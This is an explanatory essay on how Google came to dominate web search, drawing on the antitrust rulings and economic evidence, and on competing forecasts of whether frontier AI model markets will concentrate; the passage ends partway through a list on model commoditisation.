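# Why web search consolidated and whether frontier AI markets will follow

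## How search engines and the AI industry work as markets

A general search engine indexes the whole web and answers any query. Google is the largest, and Microsoft's Bing is its main American rival. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and then uses for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Google has handled about nine in ten web searches for more than a decade. Economists, judges and the companies themselves disagree about why, and about whether frontier AI will end up with one dominant supplier or several. Both debates depend on how these businesses spend and earn money, and involve a few terms from economics.

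### How a search engine works and earns money

The fullest public account of the search business is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), in which Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He describes how a search engine first uses a program called a crawler, which copies the pages on a list of websites, follows their links to further pages and copies those too. The crawler returns often because the web keeps changing. The copies go into an index, a database of the public web, and a page missing from the index cannot appear in the results.

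When someone types a query, the engine interprets it (correcting spelling, adding synonyms) and then narrows down the possible results in stages. A diagram from the trial gives rough numbers. Out of trillions of possible sources, the index holds hundreds of billions, retrieval pulls out tens of thousands, and the ranking software scores several hundred closely to pick the ten or so that the user sees first. Ranking relies partly on the words in the page and partly on click-and-query data, the record of what users search for, which results they click and whether they come back. Few firms do all of this themselves. Judge Mehta found that only Google and Bing maintained full web indexes that produce results for the public, while Yahoo and DuckDuckGo took their results from Microsoft.

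Pollock's *Is Google the Next Microsoft?*, an economics paper built on data from 2007, describes a search engine as connecting three groups: websites that supply pages, users who want them, and advertisers who want to reach the users. Only the advertisers pay, so a weaker engine cannot attract users by charging less. In the simplest version of Pollock's model, every query goes to the highest-quality engine and the market converges on monopoly, though he doubted that the real market would fit the model exactly. Neeva, a startup founded by a former Google executive, instead charged users a subscription for search without advertisements. It shut down in 2023, within four years of its launch.

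About 80% of Google's queries are non-commercial, meaning that Google does not try to show ads beside them, so they earn nothing directly. The other 20% suggest that the user may want to buy something. In practice, Google treats a query as commercial if any advertiser is willing to pay to appear beside it. A sports shop will pay to appear beside "tennis racquet", but usually no one will pay to appear beside the name of a river. Bing is similar, with ads on 20–30% of queries. Ads on a minority of searches therefore fund all the others, as well as crawling and indexing.

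Google auctions the ad space in the split second between the query and the results page. For text ads, which brought in about 80% of its search advertising revenue in 2020, advertisers bid on keywords and pay only when a user clicks. Google ranks each ad by a score equal to the bid times the predicted chance of a click, minus an adjustment for how the ad may affect users' future attention to advertising. Ignoring the adjustment, a department store that bids $4 with a 5% chance of a click scores 0.20, while a racquet specialist that bids $3 with a 10% chance scores 0.30. The specialist takes the top place despite its lower bid. In the textbook form of such an auction, it pays just enough per click to stay ahead, here a little over $2. Google also sets a minimum price and adjusts the scoring rules, so the price an advertiser pays does not depend only on rival bidders.

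### How a model developer works and earns money

An AI developer spends heavily before it has anything to sell. Training produces a file of parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine the model's output. Software adjusts these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next token (a short word or part of one) across a vast body of text and code. Further training on human ratings and automatically graded tasks turns the model into a usable assistant. A frontier training run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer also pays for researchers, data and failed experiments.

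Each request to the model uses chip time and electricity roughly in proportion to the tokens processed, so serving a long chain of reasoning (a step called inference) costs far more than serving a one-line reply. If training costs F, serving costs c per token, and the developer sells Q tokens, the average cost per token is F/Q + c.

In a hypothetical example, training a model costs $1 billion and serving it costs $2 per million tokens. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $12 per million, $10 of which is for training. The average falls to $3 at ten times that volume and to $2.10 at a hundred times. A larger developer therefore has a big cost advantage over a small rival, but only a slight one once both sell at high volume. Training costs also recur, because developers replace their leading models within months and have to earn back each model's training cost before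 a better one makes it obsolete.

Developers sell subscriptions to consumers and office workers, often for around $20 a month for a standard individual plan. They also offer free versions, whose users may later become paying customers or see advertisements, which OpenAI began placing in ChatGPT in 2026. Software firms buy access through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model, and usually pay per token. The free assistant with advertisements is most like search because users pay nothing. The API is least like search because businesses can compare prices, and a developer with a somewhat weaker model can win customers by charging less.

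Some developers give the parameters away, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and hosting companies compete to serve the same model cheaply. A developer can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Search has no close equivalent to either, since nobody can download Google's index.

### The layers of the AI industry

A model developer is one link in a chain of suppliers that people in the industry call the AI stack.

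| Layer | What it supplies | Example firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture) |
| Cloud computing | Rented computing capacity in data centres | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure |
| Models | Foundation models, through an API or as downloads | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Applications | Products for a particular use | Cursor (programming), Harvey (legal work) |
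| Devices and browsers | The screens through which people reach everything else | Apple (iPhone, Safari), Google (Android, Chrome) |

Money mostly moves up this table from the applications. A law firm pays Harvey, Harvey pays a model developer for tokens, the developer pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company buys chips. Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude belong to the application layer even though model developers run them. The same company can do well in one of these layers and badly in the other. Google works in every layer, with its own chip designs, cloud service, Gemini models, consumer products and operating system. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, which also compete with it in models. One layer can have a single dominant supplier while the next has a dozen, so whether AI will concentrate depends on the layer.

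### The economic vocabulary

Economies of scale exist when the cost of each unit falls as a firm produces more. A bakery pays the same for its oven whether it bakes ten loaves a day or a thousand. The equivalent in search is the index and the engineering around it. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google spent $8.4 billion in 2020 running its search engine, excluding payments to distributors, and another $11.1 billion running its search advertising business. Bing's entire search advertising revenue that year was $7.7 billion. A rival of Bing's size that matched Google's spending on the search engine would have lost money even before paying to run an advertising business.

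In a data feedback loop, more users give the firm more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. A navigation app, for example, uses data from drivers' phones to detect traffic jams and route other drivers around them. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in the appeals that followed the 2024 ruling, describes a longer loop for search. Better results bring more users and so more advertising revenue, which pays for further improvements and for deals that put the engine in front of still more users. The Department quotes Judge Mehta, who called this "network effects", although economists more often use that term for products such as the telephone, which become more useful directly as other people join. A data feedback loop can still be weak if additional data soon stops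 improving the product.

A switching cost is the money, time or quality that a customer loses by changing supplier. A new bank may charge nothing to move an account, but the customer still has to redirect their salary and regular bills. Changing search engine is free and takes little time, yet many people keep the default, which is the service a device or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. Switching takes more work for a company that has built software around one AI model, because it has to rewrite instructions and retest results before it can trust another.

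Multihoming means using several rival suppliers at once, such as subscribing to two film-streaming services. It weakens the leader's hold because a rival can win part of a customer's business without persuading the customer to leave. Search users seem to do little of it. An economist testifying for Google described the overlap in users between general search engines as "relatively limited". But an API customer can send easy requests to one supplier's cheap model and hard ones to another's expensive model.

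A market tips when a self-reinforcing advantage leaves it with one dominant firm. A group of friends tips toward one messaging app when enough of them use it that the others give up theirs. Economies of scale and data loops make tipping more likely, and high switching costs make it harder to reverse. Widespread multihoming and real differences in what customers want make tipping less likely.

### Measuring concentration

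A market share is one firm's portion of the sales, users or usage in a market. The figure means little without a stated unit and market boundary. Judge Mehta found that Google had 89.2% of American general search queries in 2020. He left Amazon and social media out of that market because people do not treat them as substitutes for a general search engine. He found that Google had no monopoly power in the wider market for search advertising, which includes ads on shopping sites such as Amazon. The unit matters just as much in AI, where a developer with hundreds of millions of free users may lead in users but trail in revenue.

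The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration as the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI is 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in this example has 40% of the market but contributes more than half of the index. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Judge Mehta's figures for American search in 2020 give an HHI of about 8,000.

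American officials use the index mainly to judge mergers. The current thresholds come from *Guideline 1* of the Merger Guidelines, which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. A market with an HHI above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. The agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market.

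When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400, and the presumption would apply. Companies can try to rebut it with evidence.

Older articles often give higher cut-offs because the 2010 guidelines set the presumption at an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 version went back to the numbers the agencies used from 1982 until 2010. In February 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a handbook for lawyers, describes them as still shaping enforcement. The guidelines do not bind judges, and they do not apply to a firm that grows large without buying other companies, which is why the government brought its search case against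 Google under the Sherman Act's ban on monopolization.

### Share, profit and staying power

High market share, high profits and an unassailable position are different things, and the evidence for each is different. Yahoo already had hundreds of millions of users in 1998, the year Google was founded, but share alone did not protect it, and by 2009 it had stopped crawling the web. An AI developer can lead in usage and still lose money for years because it spends its revenue, and its investors' money, on the next model. Another can charge a premium for the best model until a competitor matches it a few months later.

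American monopoly law is mainly concerned with whether a firm's power lasts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia defined monopoly power as the power to control prices or exclude competition, and noted that a firm can have it without ever having collected monopoly profits. Direct proof is rare, but there was some in Google's case. A 2020 internal study found that the company would lose no search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. Google's advertising experiments also suggest monopoly power. For six weeks in 2017, it charged 15% of advertisers much higher prices for ads with extra links and text. Half of the initial revenue gain lasted, and advertisers did not drop the extras in notable numbers.

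For search itself, Judge Mehta based his finding mainly on indirect evidence: Google had a large and lasting market share, protected by barriers to entry. He named four barriers: the cost of building a search engine, Google's control of the main routes to users, its brand, and its scale in user data. Google replied that new firms such as Neeva and DuckDuckGo had entered, and that it had overtaken Yahoo. The judge answered that entry proves little when the new firms win hardly any business. DuckDuckGo had only about 2% of queries after more than a decade. Pollock treats the underlying question as one of contestability, meaning whether a market with one very large firm can stay competitive because challengers could still displace it. He thought search would probably become less contestable, even if it was contestable when he wrote.

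A barrier to entry can arise without wrongdoing. Judge Mehta accepted that Google's brand owed much to the quality of its search engine, but still counted the brand as a barrier.

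## How Google came to handle nine in ten searches

In 1998, when two Stanford students started Google, people searched the web with AltaVista, Excite, Lycos, Infoseek, HotBot and several other engines. Most of the companies behind them wanted their sites to be portals, home pages that kept visitors with news, email and shopping. They treated search as one feature among several. Yahoo, the largest portal, had begun as a directory that human editors compiled, and it bought its search results from other firms.

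Google's results were better, largely because of how it ranked pages. Older engines relied mainly on the words in a page, so a page that repeated "cheap flights" fifty times could rank well for that search. Google's founders also used the links between pages. Their formula, PageRank, scores a page by the chance that someone following links at random, and occasionally jumping to a random page, would be on it at any given moment. A link from a high-scoring page therefore counts for more than a link from an obscure one. PageRank needed a copy of the web but no record of what users did, so it worked when Google had hardly any users.

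### The field narrows

Yahoo bought its search results from a firm called Inktomi until 2000 and then from Google, according to Pollock. The switch helped a future rival, because for about four years visitors to one of the busiest sites on the web saw what Google could do. Microsoft's portal, MSN, also bought its results from other companies. In 2003 Yahoo acquired Inktomi and the advertising company Overture, which had just bought two other search engines, AltaVista and AlltheWeb. In 2004 Yahoo replaced Google's results with its own.

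That effort lasted about five years. In 2009 Yahoo agreed to take its results from Microsoft, and the two companies pooled their user data, mainly to compete with Google. Microsoft had licensed an outside engine in 1998, built its own in 2005 and launched Bing in 2009. By then only two companies in the American market still indexed the whole web.

Market share figures from the early years are rough because many counts recorded visitors to a site rather than searches. This overstated the portals' shares, since people also went to Yahoo to read their email. In Pollock's data, Google and Yahoo together had over 70% of the market in 2002, when Google was still supplying Yahoo's results. In September 2007 Google had 59% of American searches by one firm's count. Michael Whinston, the economist who testified for the Department of Justice, put the figure at 80% by 2009. The 2007 and 2009 figures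 come from different data, so differences in method may explain part of the increase.

The record for 2020 is firmer, and Google does not contest it.

| Search engine | Share of US queries, all devices | Share of US queries, mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 89.2% | 94.9% |
| Bing | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Yahoo | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| DuckDuckGo | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Others | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Yahoo and DuckDuckGo got their results from Microsoft, so Google's and Microsoft's indexes supplied the results for about 99% of American searches. Bing's share has never risen above 12%. Google's share on desktop computers was 84%, only slightly higher than its overall share in 2009, when phones still accounted for a small part of search. Much of its later gain therefore came from the move to mobile, where it was strongest.

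### Entrants that failed

Neeva was the best-equipped American challenger of the past decade. Its founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, had run Google's advertising and commerce business, and he raised two large rounds of venture capital. Neeva began by licensing Bing's results, but by 2022 its own crawler, index and AI-based ranking model answered about 60% of its queries. It still closed in May 2023, and Snowflake, a data company, bought what was left.

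Ramaswamy told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Neeva failed because it could not get enough people into the habit of using it. Most browsers would not include it in their list of search options. Google blamed the subscription fee. Judge Mehta thought the fee was only part of the reason, and that poor access to users contributed significantly. Neeva both charged a fee and had worse access to users than Google, so its failure cannot show which mattered more.

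Cliqz, a Munich company backed by the publisher Hubert Burda Media, built its own search index and made its engine the default in its own free browser, which was designed for privacy. Few people installed the browser, and the company shut down in 2020. Members of the Cliqz team later built another engine, Tailcat, which the browser maker Brave bought in 2021 and turned into Brave Search.

Few others have tried. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that venture capitalists regard search as the "biggest no fly zone" in Silicon Valley. Apple has the money and the devices, and already maintains an index, but it estimated that running a full search engine would cost an extra $6 billion a year. It has chosen to take a share of Google's advertising revenue instead.

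### The case for a better product

Google says it won because people prefer its search engine. In its appeal brief, Google (2026) argues that it built the best engine, kept improving it, and saw before Microsoft did that search would move to phones. Judge Mehta accepted all of this as fact. Apple's evidence also supported Google's account. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who negotiated with Google, called choosing it a "no brainer". Hal Varian, Google's chief economist for many years, argued that the company stayed ahead more because of its engineers' skill with data than because of the amount of data they held.

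Even a modest lead in quality could produce such a lopsided market if every query goes to the best engine, as in Pollock's model. That requires most people to agree on which engine is best.

Most Windows users search with Google even though their device steers them elsewhere, which suggests that preference drives market share. A new Windows PC comes with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing, yet Google handles 80% of searches on Windows, and "google.com" is one of the most common searches on Bing.

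Geoffrey Manne, a scholar of law and economics, makes the same argument using the Firefox browser, which switched its American default from Google to Yahoo in December 2014. Manne (2025), in *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case*, notes that about 20 percentage points of Firefox's searches moved to Yahoo, but that Google's share of the whole market barely changed and within six months was higher than before. He infers that preference, rather than defaults, may be the main reason for Google's success. The return of so many Firefox users to Google supports him, but the figure for the whole market is much weaker evidence because Firefox is a small browser. If Firefox has a tenth of desktop browsing, the share Judge Mehta gives, a 20-point shift on Firefox moves only about 2 points of desktop search.

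Google's account fits desktop search less well. Judge Mehta found that Bing's quality on desktop computers matched Google's, yet Google kept 84% of desktop queries. The evidence on quality conflicts. Google cites a 2021 Apple study as finding its engine superior to Bing wherever people search, but Judge Mehta elsewhere cites the same page of the same exhibit for the finding that Bing did better on desktop for overall preference. Users may have formed the habit of using Google, and come to trust the brand, when it was clearly ahead, in which case its desktop share would still be a reward for past quality.

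Users also seem slow to leave when search results get worse. In Google's 2020 study of worse results, quality dropped about twice as much as it would if Google removed Wikipedia from its index, yet search revenue fell by less than 1% over about three months. A Google engineer cautioned that a much larger drop might drive away far more people, and three months may be too short for a reputation to fade. Even so, if the quality gap between Google and a rival is smaller than the drop in the experiment, quality alone probably gives users only a weak reason to stay.

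### The case for a data feedback loop

Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, testified that Bing was stuck in a "vicious cycle", in which the feedback loop that helps Google works against Bing. Bing's small size also kept it from getting some information from other companies. One online travel firm refused to share its listings because too few people would see them on Bing.

The Department of Justice makes this cycle central to its case. If the Department is right, one firm should come to dominate search even without any contracts. The leader should pull further ahead and the runner-up should shrink, as happened between 2009 and 2020. Two smaller firms should also benefit from pooling their data, which is why Microsoft wanted Yahoo's.

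The loop does not explain Google's initial lead. Google overtook a far larger Yahoo by using links to help rank pages. One possible reply is that the web was small then and engines made little use of clicks, so an early lead in users mattered less. Judge Mehta took a similar view of the costs of entry, writing that the next great search engine, if there is one, will not come out of a rented garage.

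The feedback loop between data and users explains Bing less well. Microsoft has spent nearly $100 billion on search over two decades and has had Yahoo's data as well as its own. On desktop, where Edge sends Bing a steady flow of queries, that was enough for it to match Google's quality. Judge Mehta treated this as evidence that data improves results, and it is. But the loop also depends on better results bringing in more users, and on desktop they mostly did not, so something other than quality was keeping people with Google. The two sides' experts also disagreed sharply about how much additional data improves a search engine that already has a lot.

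### The case for bought distribution

Judge Mehta's explanation begins with the fact that very few people reach a search engine by going to its website. On Apple devices, less than 5% of Google's queries come from people who go to google.com. Most people use the search bar that came with their phone or browser, and in 2021 Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla, wireless carriers and others more than $26 billion to make that bar lead to Google. These contracts covered about half of all American searches.

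He reasoned that the contracts were exclusive in practice because few users changed the default setting. They therefore closed off rivals' best route to half the market, usually for several years at a time. Without those searches, rivals lacked the data to improve, particularly on phones, so they and investors had less reason to put money into search. Meanwhile, Google's larger volume of searches improved its results and its advertising, and it spent part of the extra revenue on the next round of contracts. He thus linked the data loop to the defaults, since each contract brought in the data and money that made Google the obvious choice for the next one.

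He illustrated the cycle with a thought experiment about Firefox, a fairly small browser. To persuade Mozilla, its developer, to leave Google, a newcomer would have to build an engine of similar quality, build an advertising business that earned as much from each search, and cover Mozilla's losses if some users went back to Google anyway. This would take billions of dollars, and the newcomer would need to collect its user data somewhere other than the main defaults. Cue told the court that there was "no price" at which Apple would have preloaded Bing. In 22 years a rival displaced Google from a default only once, when Mozilla switched Firefox to Yahoo, and Mozilla returned to Google three years later.

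On this account, a default should hold users even when it points to an engine most people would not choose. Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, offers some support, with Bing getting about 80% of searches and Google 20%. Those figures exaggerate the effect, since many people who dislike Bing have left for Google's Chrome browser, and those who remain include some who like Microsoft's products. Judge Mehta allowed for this but still thought the default accounted for much of the difference.

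Defaults do not easily explain Google's share on Windows, where Microsoft controls the default and Google still has 80% of searches. Google already had that share around the time it launched Chrome in 2008, so Chrome cannot have created it. Judge Mehta answered that defaults have less effect when the default engine is worse and the alternative is a famous brand. That is plausible, but it means quality and reputation can overcome a default, at least on a computer.

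Timing is a bigger problem for explaining Google's lead by its contracts. Google had 80% of American searches by 2009, and it points out that the government's expert examined the contracts' effects only from 2014 onward. The Department of Justice notes that Google first paid Apple for exclusivity in 2005, because it was worried that Yahoo might take its place. But Safari then ran mostly on Macs, which were a small part of the market. In Britain and Australia, Google had passed 80% by September 2007, before Apple sold the iPhone in either country, so contracts with phone makers cannot explain that lead.

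Judge Mehta wrote that the case concerned how Google kept its monopoly, and that Google may have won its initial position fairly. He applied a legal test that asks whether Google's contracts "reasonably appear capable" of contributing significantly to the monopoly, which does not require proof that Google would have lost share without them. He also declined to rely on the government's estimate of a market without the contracts. His liability ruling is therefore strong evidence that the contracts helped, but it does not measure how much.

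A year later, in his remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) more explicitly rejected the idea that the contracts were the only reason Google kept its monopoly. He credited Google's engineering and noted that Microsoft had missed the shift to mobile. He also wrote that people's tendency to stick with defaults and the advantage of having more users are features of the search market that Google did not create. In his view, the contracts ensured that Google got the most out of both. He judged the causal link between the contracts and the monopoly strong enough to justify banning exclusive deals and ordering Google to share some data, but not breaking up the company.

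Both sides have appealed. Google argues that the judge never found that Apple or Mozilla would have picked a rival under different terms, and that offering the best product at the best price cannot be illegal. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its filing to the appeals court: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The Department of Justice replies that even a firm with the best product has no right to stop others from improving theirs. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for oral argument as soon as December 9.

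The evidence suggests that different causes mattered at different times. Better results probably explain most of Google's rise to 80%, since it got there even though Microsoft's defaults worked against it on most computers. The contracts probably mattered more after 2009, when search moved to phones and Google secured the main defaults there before any rival had a good mobile product. No one has shown how much of the later rise to 89% would have happened if Google hadn't paid for defaults.

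### Countries where Google did not win

Search has also concentrated outside the United States, though not always around Google. Russia, China, South Korea and Czechia each had a home-grown leader, and these cases offer a rough check on the three explanations.

China is the least useful of the four because of state policy. Google opened a censored Chinese site in 2006 and withdrew it in 2010 after a hacking attack and a dispute over censorship, and the authorities later blocked its services. Baidu's dominance since then is therefore weak evidence about search as a business. But Baidu was ahead before Google left. Pollock cites figures from early 2008 that put Baidu at over 60% of Chinese searches and Google at about 26%. Those figures are also hard to interpret, because the authorities had blocked Google's main site for a time in 2002 and users in China often found it slow.

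Yandex launched in Russia in 1997, a year before Google was founded, and handled the language better. Russian words change their endings according to their role in the sentence, and Yandex recognised these different forms from the start. Google narrowed the gap as Android phones spread with its search engine preinstalled. Yandex recovered ground on Android after a 2017 settlement with the Russian competition authority opened those phones to rival engines. This is good evidence that distribution matters, because the change in access came before the change in share. Figures since 2022 are far less informative, because Google stopped selling advertisements in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and the state has favoured domestic services.

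In South Korea the local leader was Naver, which started in 1999, when there was little to read online in Korean. Naver filled the gap with a service where users answered one another's questions, and for years it kept other companies' crawlers away from much of that material, so Google could not rank it. Naver was better for Koreans partly because of content it controlled, a factor that a general theory of ranking quality leaves out. It also kept a large share although most Korean phones run Android, which counts against the view that preinstallation decides the outcome. Some current counts put Naver first, and others put Google first.

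Czechia is probably the cleanest comparison, since the state did not block Google or favour its rival. Seznam, which started in 1996, was the leading Czech search engine until the early 2010s. Google then overtook it as Android phones became common, and in 2020 Seznam demanded damages from Google over the terms on which phone makers could license Android. The timing fits Seznam's complaint, but Google's Czech results were also improving in those years, and Seznam could draw its users, data and advertising revenue from only about ten million Czech speakers. Seznam's loss is what we would expect under any of these three explanations.

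## Four forecasts for the frontier AI market

Someone who thinks Google bought its lasting position in search will want to know who can buy the routes to AI users. Someone who thinks scale made the difference will ask how much scale an AI developer needs. Forecasts for AI divide along similar lines, and four of them cover most of what economists, lawyers and competition authorities have written:

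- Google carries its position in search over to AI.
- Training costs leave room for only a few developers.
- Models become interchangeable, and their prices fall towards the cost of running them.
- Developers keep competing hard, but the firms that supply their chips and cloud computing hold the power.

These forecasts partly concern different layers of the AI stack, so more than one could come true. For example, Google could dominate consumer assistants while software firms still choose among many models through APIs.

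### Google repeats its success in search

The argument has four steps:

1. Google's search monopoly gave it more cash, computing power and data than any AI startup could gather.
2. Google owns or can buy the main routes to users, including the search page, the Chrome browser, Android phones and the defaults on iPhones.
3. Assistants and search engines are merging into one kind of product, so a lead in search helps in AI.
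4. People who arrive through Google's routes supply data that improves its answers, which makes the lead harder to close.

Google set up its first deep-learning team in 2011, when it already dominated search. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, a leading AI research startup, for $650 million. In 2017 eight Google employees published the transformer, the design that modern language models still use. Ramzanali and Thayer, who filed a brief in the search appeals, argue that search profits paid for all of this. They add that Google gains even if another developer wins, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells computing to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

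Google could also distribute its AI through products people already used. It put AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries, above its search results and reached billions of people at once, and it built Gemini into Gmail, Maps and Drive. OpenAI and Anthropic own no comparable products. Google can also reach people through products it does not own. In January 2026, it and Apple announced that Gemini would power Siri, the iPhone's assistant.

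The American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust advocacy group, makes the argument about payments most clearly in its *Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in the same appeals. Judge Mehta's remedies ruling let Google keep paying for default placement as long as the deals were not exclusive, partly because the "astonishing" flow of money into AI gave him hope that Google would not simply outbid everyone if better products appeared. The group replies that Google pays out of revenue that its monopoly produced, so rivals cannot match its bids. Google also bases its AI answers on a search index that rivals lack. The judge ordered Google to share some search data, but the group argues that better data does not give a rival a way to reach users.

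Cristian Santesteban makes the most careful case that search and AI will reinforce each other. He separates the model that writes an answer from what he calls the search stack, which the model draws on: the index, the ranking software, and fresh local and shopping information. He accepts that Google faces serious competition in models, but a model needs a fresh index to answer questions such as which pharmacies are open tonight, and few firms have one.

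A search company also learns more from AI answers than from clicks on links. It can see whether the answer ended the search, what the person asked next, and sometimes what they bought. Defaults influence where people ask their questions, so a default payment may now buy better data than it used to.

Santesteban, who has consulted for a client opposed to Google in search and advertising technology, presents this as a risk to test. He would check whether changing a default moves AI sessions permanently, and whether Google's AI answers draw people away from chatbots or only from engines such as Bing. He would also check whether independent rivals can afford the going price of a default, and whether the extra sessions measurably improve the answers. If additional data soon stops helping, Google would keep an advantage in distribution, but that advantage would not compound.

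In *Is consumer AI heading for a duopoly?*, Gabriel Weinberg expects ChatGPT and Gemini to win the consumer market. Weinberg founded DuckDuckGo, which competes with Google, so he has a stake in the question. He recalls that Google promoted Chrome on its search page until Chrome led the browser market, and he thinks it is promoting Gemini the same way. He expects ChatGPT to survive because of its head start. When he wrote, people were downloading Gemini about as often as ChatGPT, and no other assistant came close. He thinks the others lack distribution, though they might gain it through partnerships or mergers between AI companies, browsers and smaller search engines.

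ChatGPT's history is the main difficulty for this forecast. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in August 2026, although it started without a search engine, a browser or a phone to promote it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had the money, the computing power and the transformer, but startups overtook it.

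Ramzanali and Thayer say that ChatGPT surprised Google, which then used its distribution to catch up. Google announced a billion monthly users for Gemini five days after OpenAI reported the same figure for ChatGPT, which suggests that distribution can bring in users quickly. But in November 2025 Google had also launched Gemini 3, a model strong enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from distribution and how much from quality.

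The forecast is weakest for business customers, since a software firm doesn't choose a model based on what came with its phones. Ramzanali and Thayer cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 88% of API revenue in late 2025, with Google at 21%, so at least one of the other two must have had a third or more.

### Training costs leave room for only a few developers

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing Q units, this means C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) however the output is divided. A market in which each developer pays F for training and c per token fits this definition, because one developer serving the whole market spends F + cQ, while two sharing it spend 2F + cQ. Competition must therefore bring some benefit, such as lower prices or faster progress, to justify a second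 developer's training cost.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, who studies AI policy, applied this reasoning to AI in a paper that they revised twice as the market changed. In September 2023, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) described a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models, because training was expensive and serving each customer was cheap. One model could also do many jobs, so a developer that had trained it to write could sell it for programming at little extra cost. An early leader could tie up scarce chips, data and researchers, making it even harder for competitors to enter.

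The 2023 market fitted this description. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models, and OpenAI clearly led in users. Vipra and Korinek already expected intense competition behind the frontier, much of it from open-weight models. But they suggested that governments might have to regulate the leading frontier developers somewhat like public utilities.

By April 2024, Korinek and Vipra were writing of a tendency towards "concentration" instead of "natural monopoly" in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024). Seven months later, their *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) described fierce competition. Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4, and several of their models were free to download. The top two models' ratings implied that users would prefer the leader's answer only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of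 its founding. Prices seemed to barely cover the cost of running the models.

Korinek and Vipra kept their economic argument but changed its timing, writing that scale economies might concentrate the market in the future. They compared AI to the digital platforms of the early 2000s. A first mover opened the market, many rivals followed, and most of them lost money for years in the hope of outlasting the others. After a shake-out, one or a few platforms earned monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra suspected that rising costs had already pushed some small AI developers out of the market. In 2024, for instance, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology.

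The precedent makes the forecast hard to refute in the short run, because one would expect fierce competition both before a shake-out and in a market that will never have one. The forecast also depends on training costs growing faster than revenue. If costs rise and the market stays the same size, it can support fewer developers, a relationship that economists study with models of free entry. But if costs and revenue both triple, there is room for about as many developers as before. Korinek and Vipra said it was unclear whether the investment required or the expected profits would grow faster.

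They also compared AI with platforms on the other forces that produce a single winner. A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when someone else joins, so network effects are much weaker than in social media. User data helps, but they did not consider it the main source of better models. They cited work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a data loop can even favour firms that are behind, if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. But they expected habit to protect a leading assistant, as it protects a platform.

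One of their mechanisms has no real parallel in search. Developers use their own models to write code and help with research, so the developer with the best internal model should make faster progress on the next one. Its lead then grows with each generation, unless further progress gets harder quickly enough to cancel the advantage. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and the leader gets far enough ahead to dominate the market.

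Evidence for this loop was thin in 2024, when Korinek and Vipra cited Google's statement that AI produced over a quarter of its new code. Models have taken on much more of the work since, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier, as Narayanan and Kapur observe in *Up the Stack*. This is evidence against a strong loop so far, perhaps because rivals get almost as large a speedup from their own models as the leader does. It is weaker evidence against a loop that begins only when models can do most of the research themselves.

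Korinek and Vipra also worried that a large technology company could squeeze a developer that depended on it. Their example was Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and a developer of competing models. OpenAI has since spread its computing across several providers, including Google. It now depends less on Microsoft but buys computing from two rivals instead of one.

### Models become interchangeable

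Suppose two developers sell models that customers cannot tell apart, and each spends $2 to serve a million tokens. If one charges $3, the other can charge $2.90 and take every customer. The first will then try $2.80, and they will keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $2, where neither earns anything towards its training costs. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate profit.

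Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow there, argue that selling access to models comes unusually close to these conditions:

- The leading models perform alike, and public benchmarks let customers see it.
- Developers have similar costs, because new methods spread quickly.
- One developer can serve the whole market, whereas railways often had a local monopoly.
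- Developers can change prices freely, and cheaper models a little behind the frontier make it hard for the leaders to keep prices up together.
- Routing software lets customers send their requests to a different developer with little effort.

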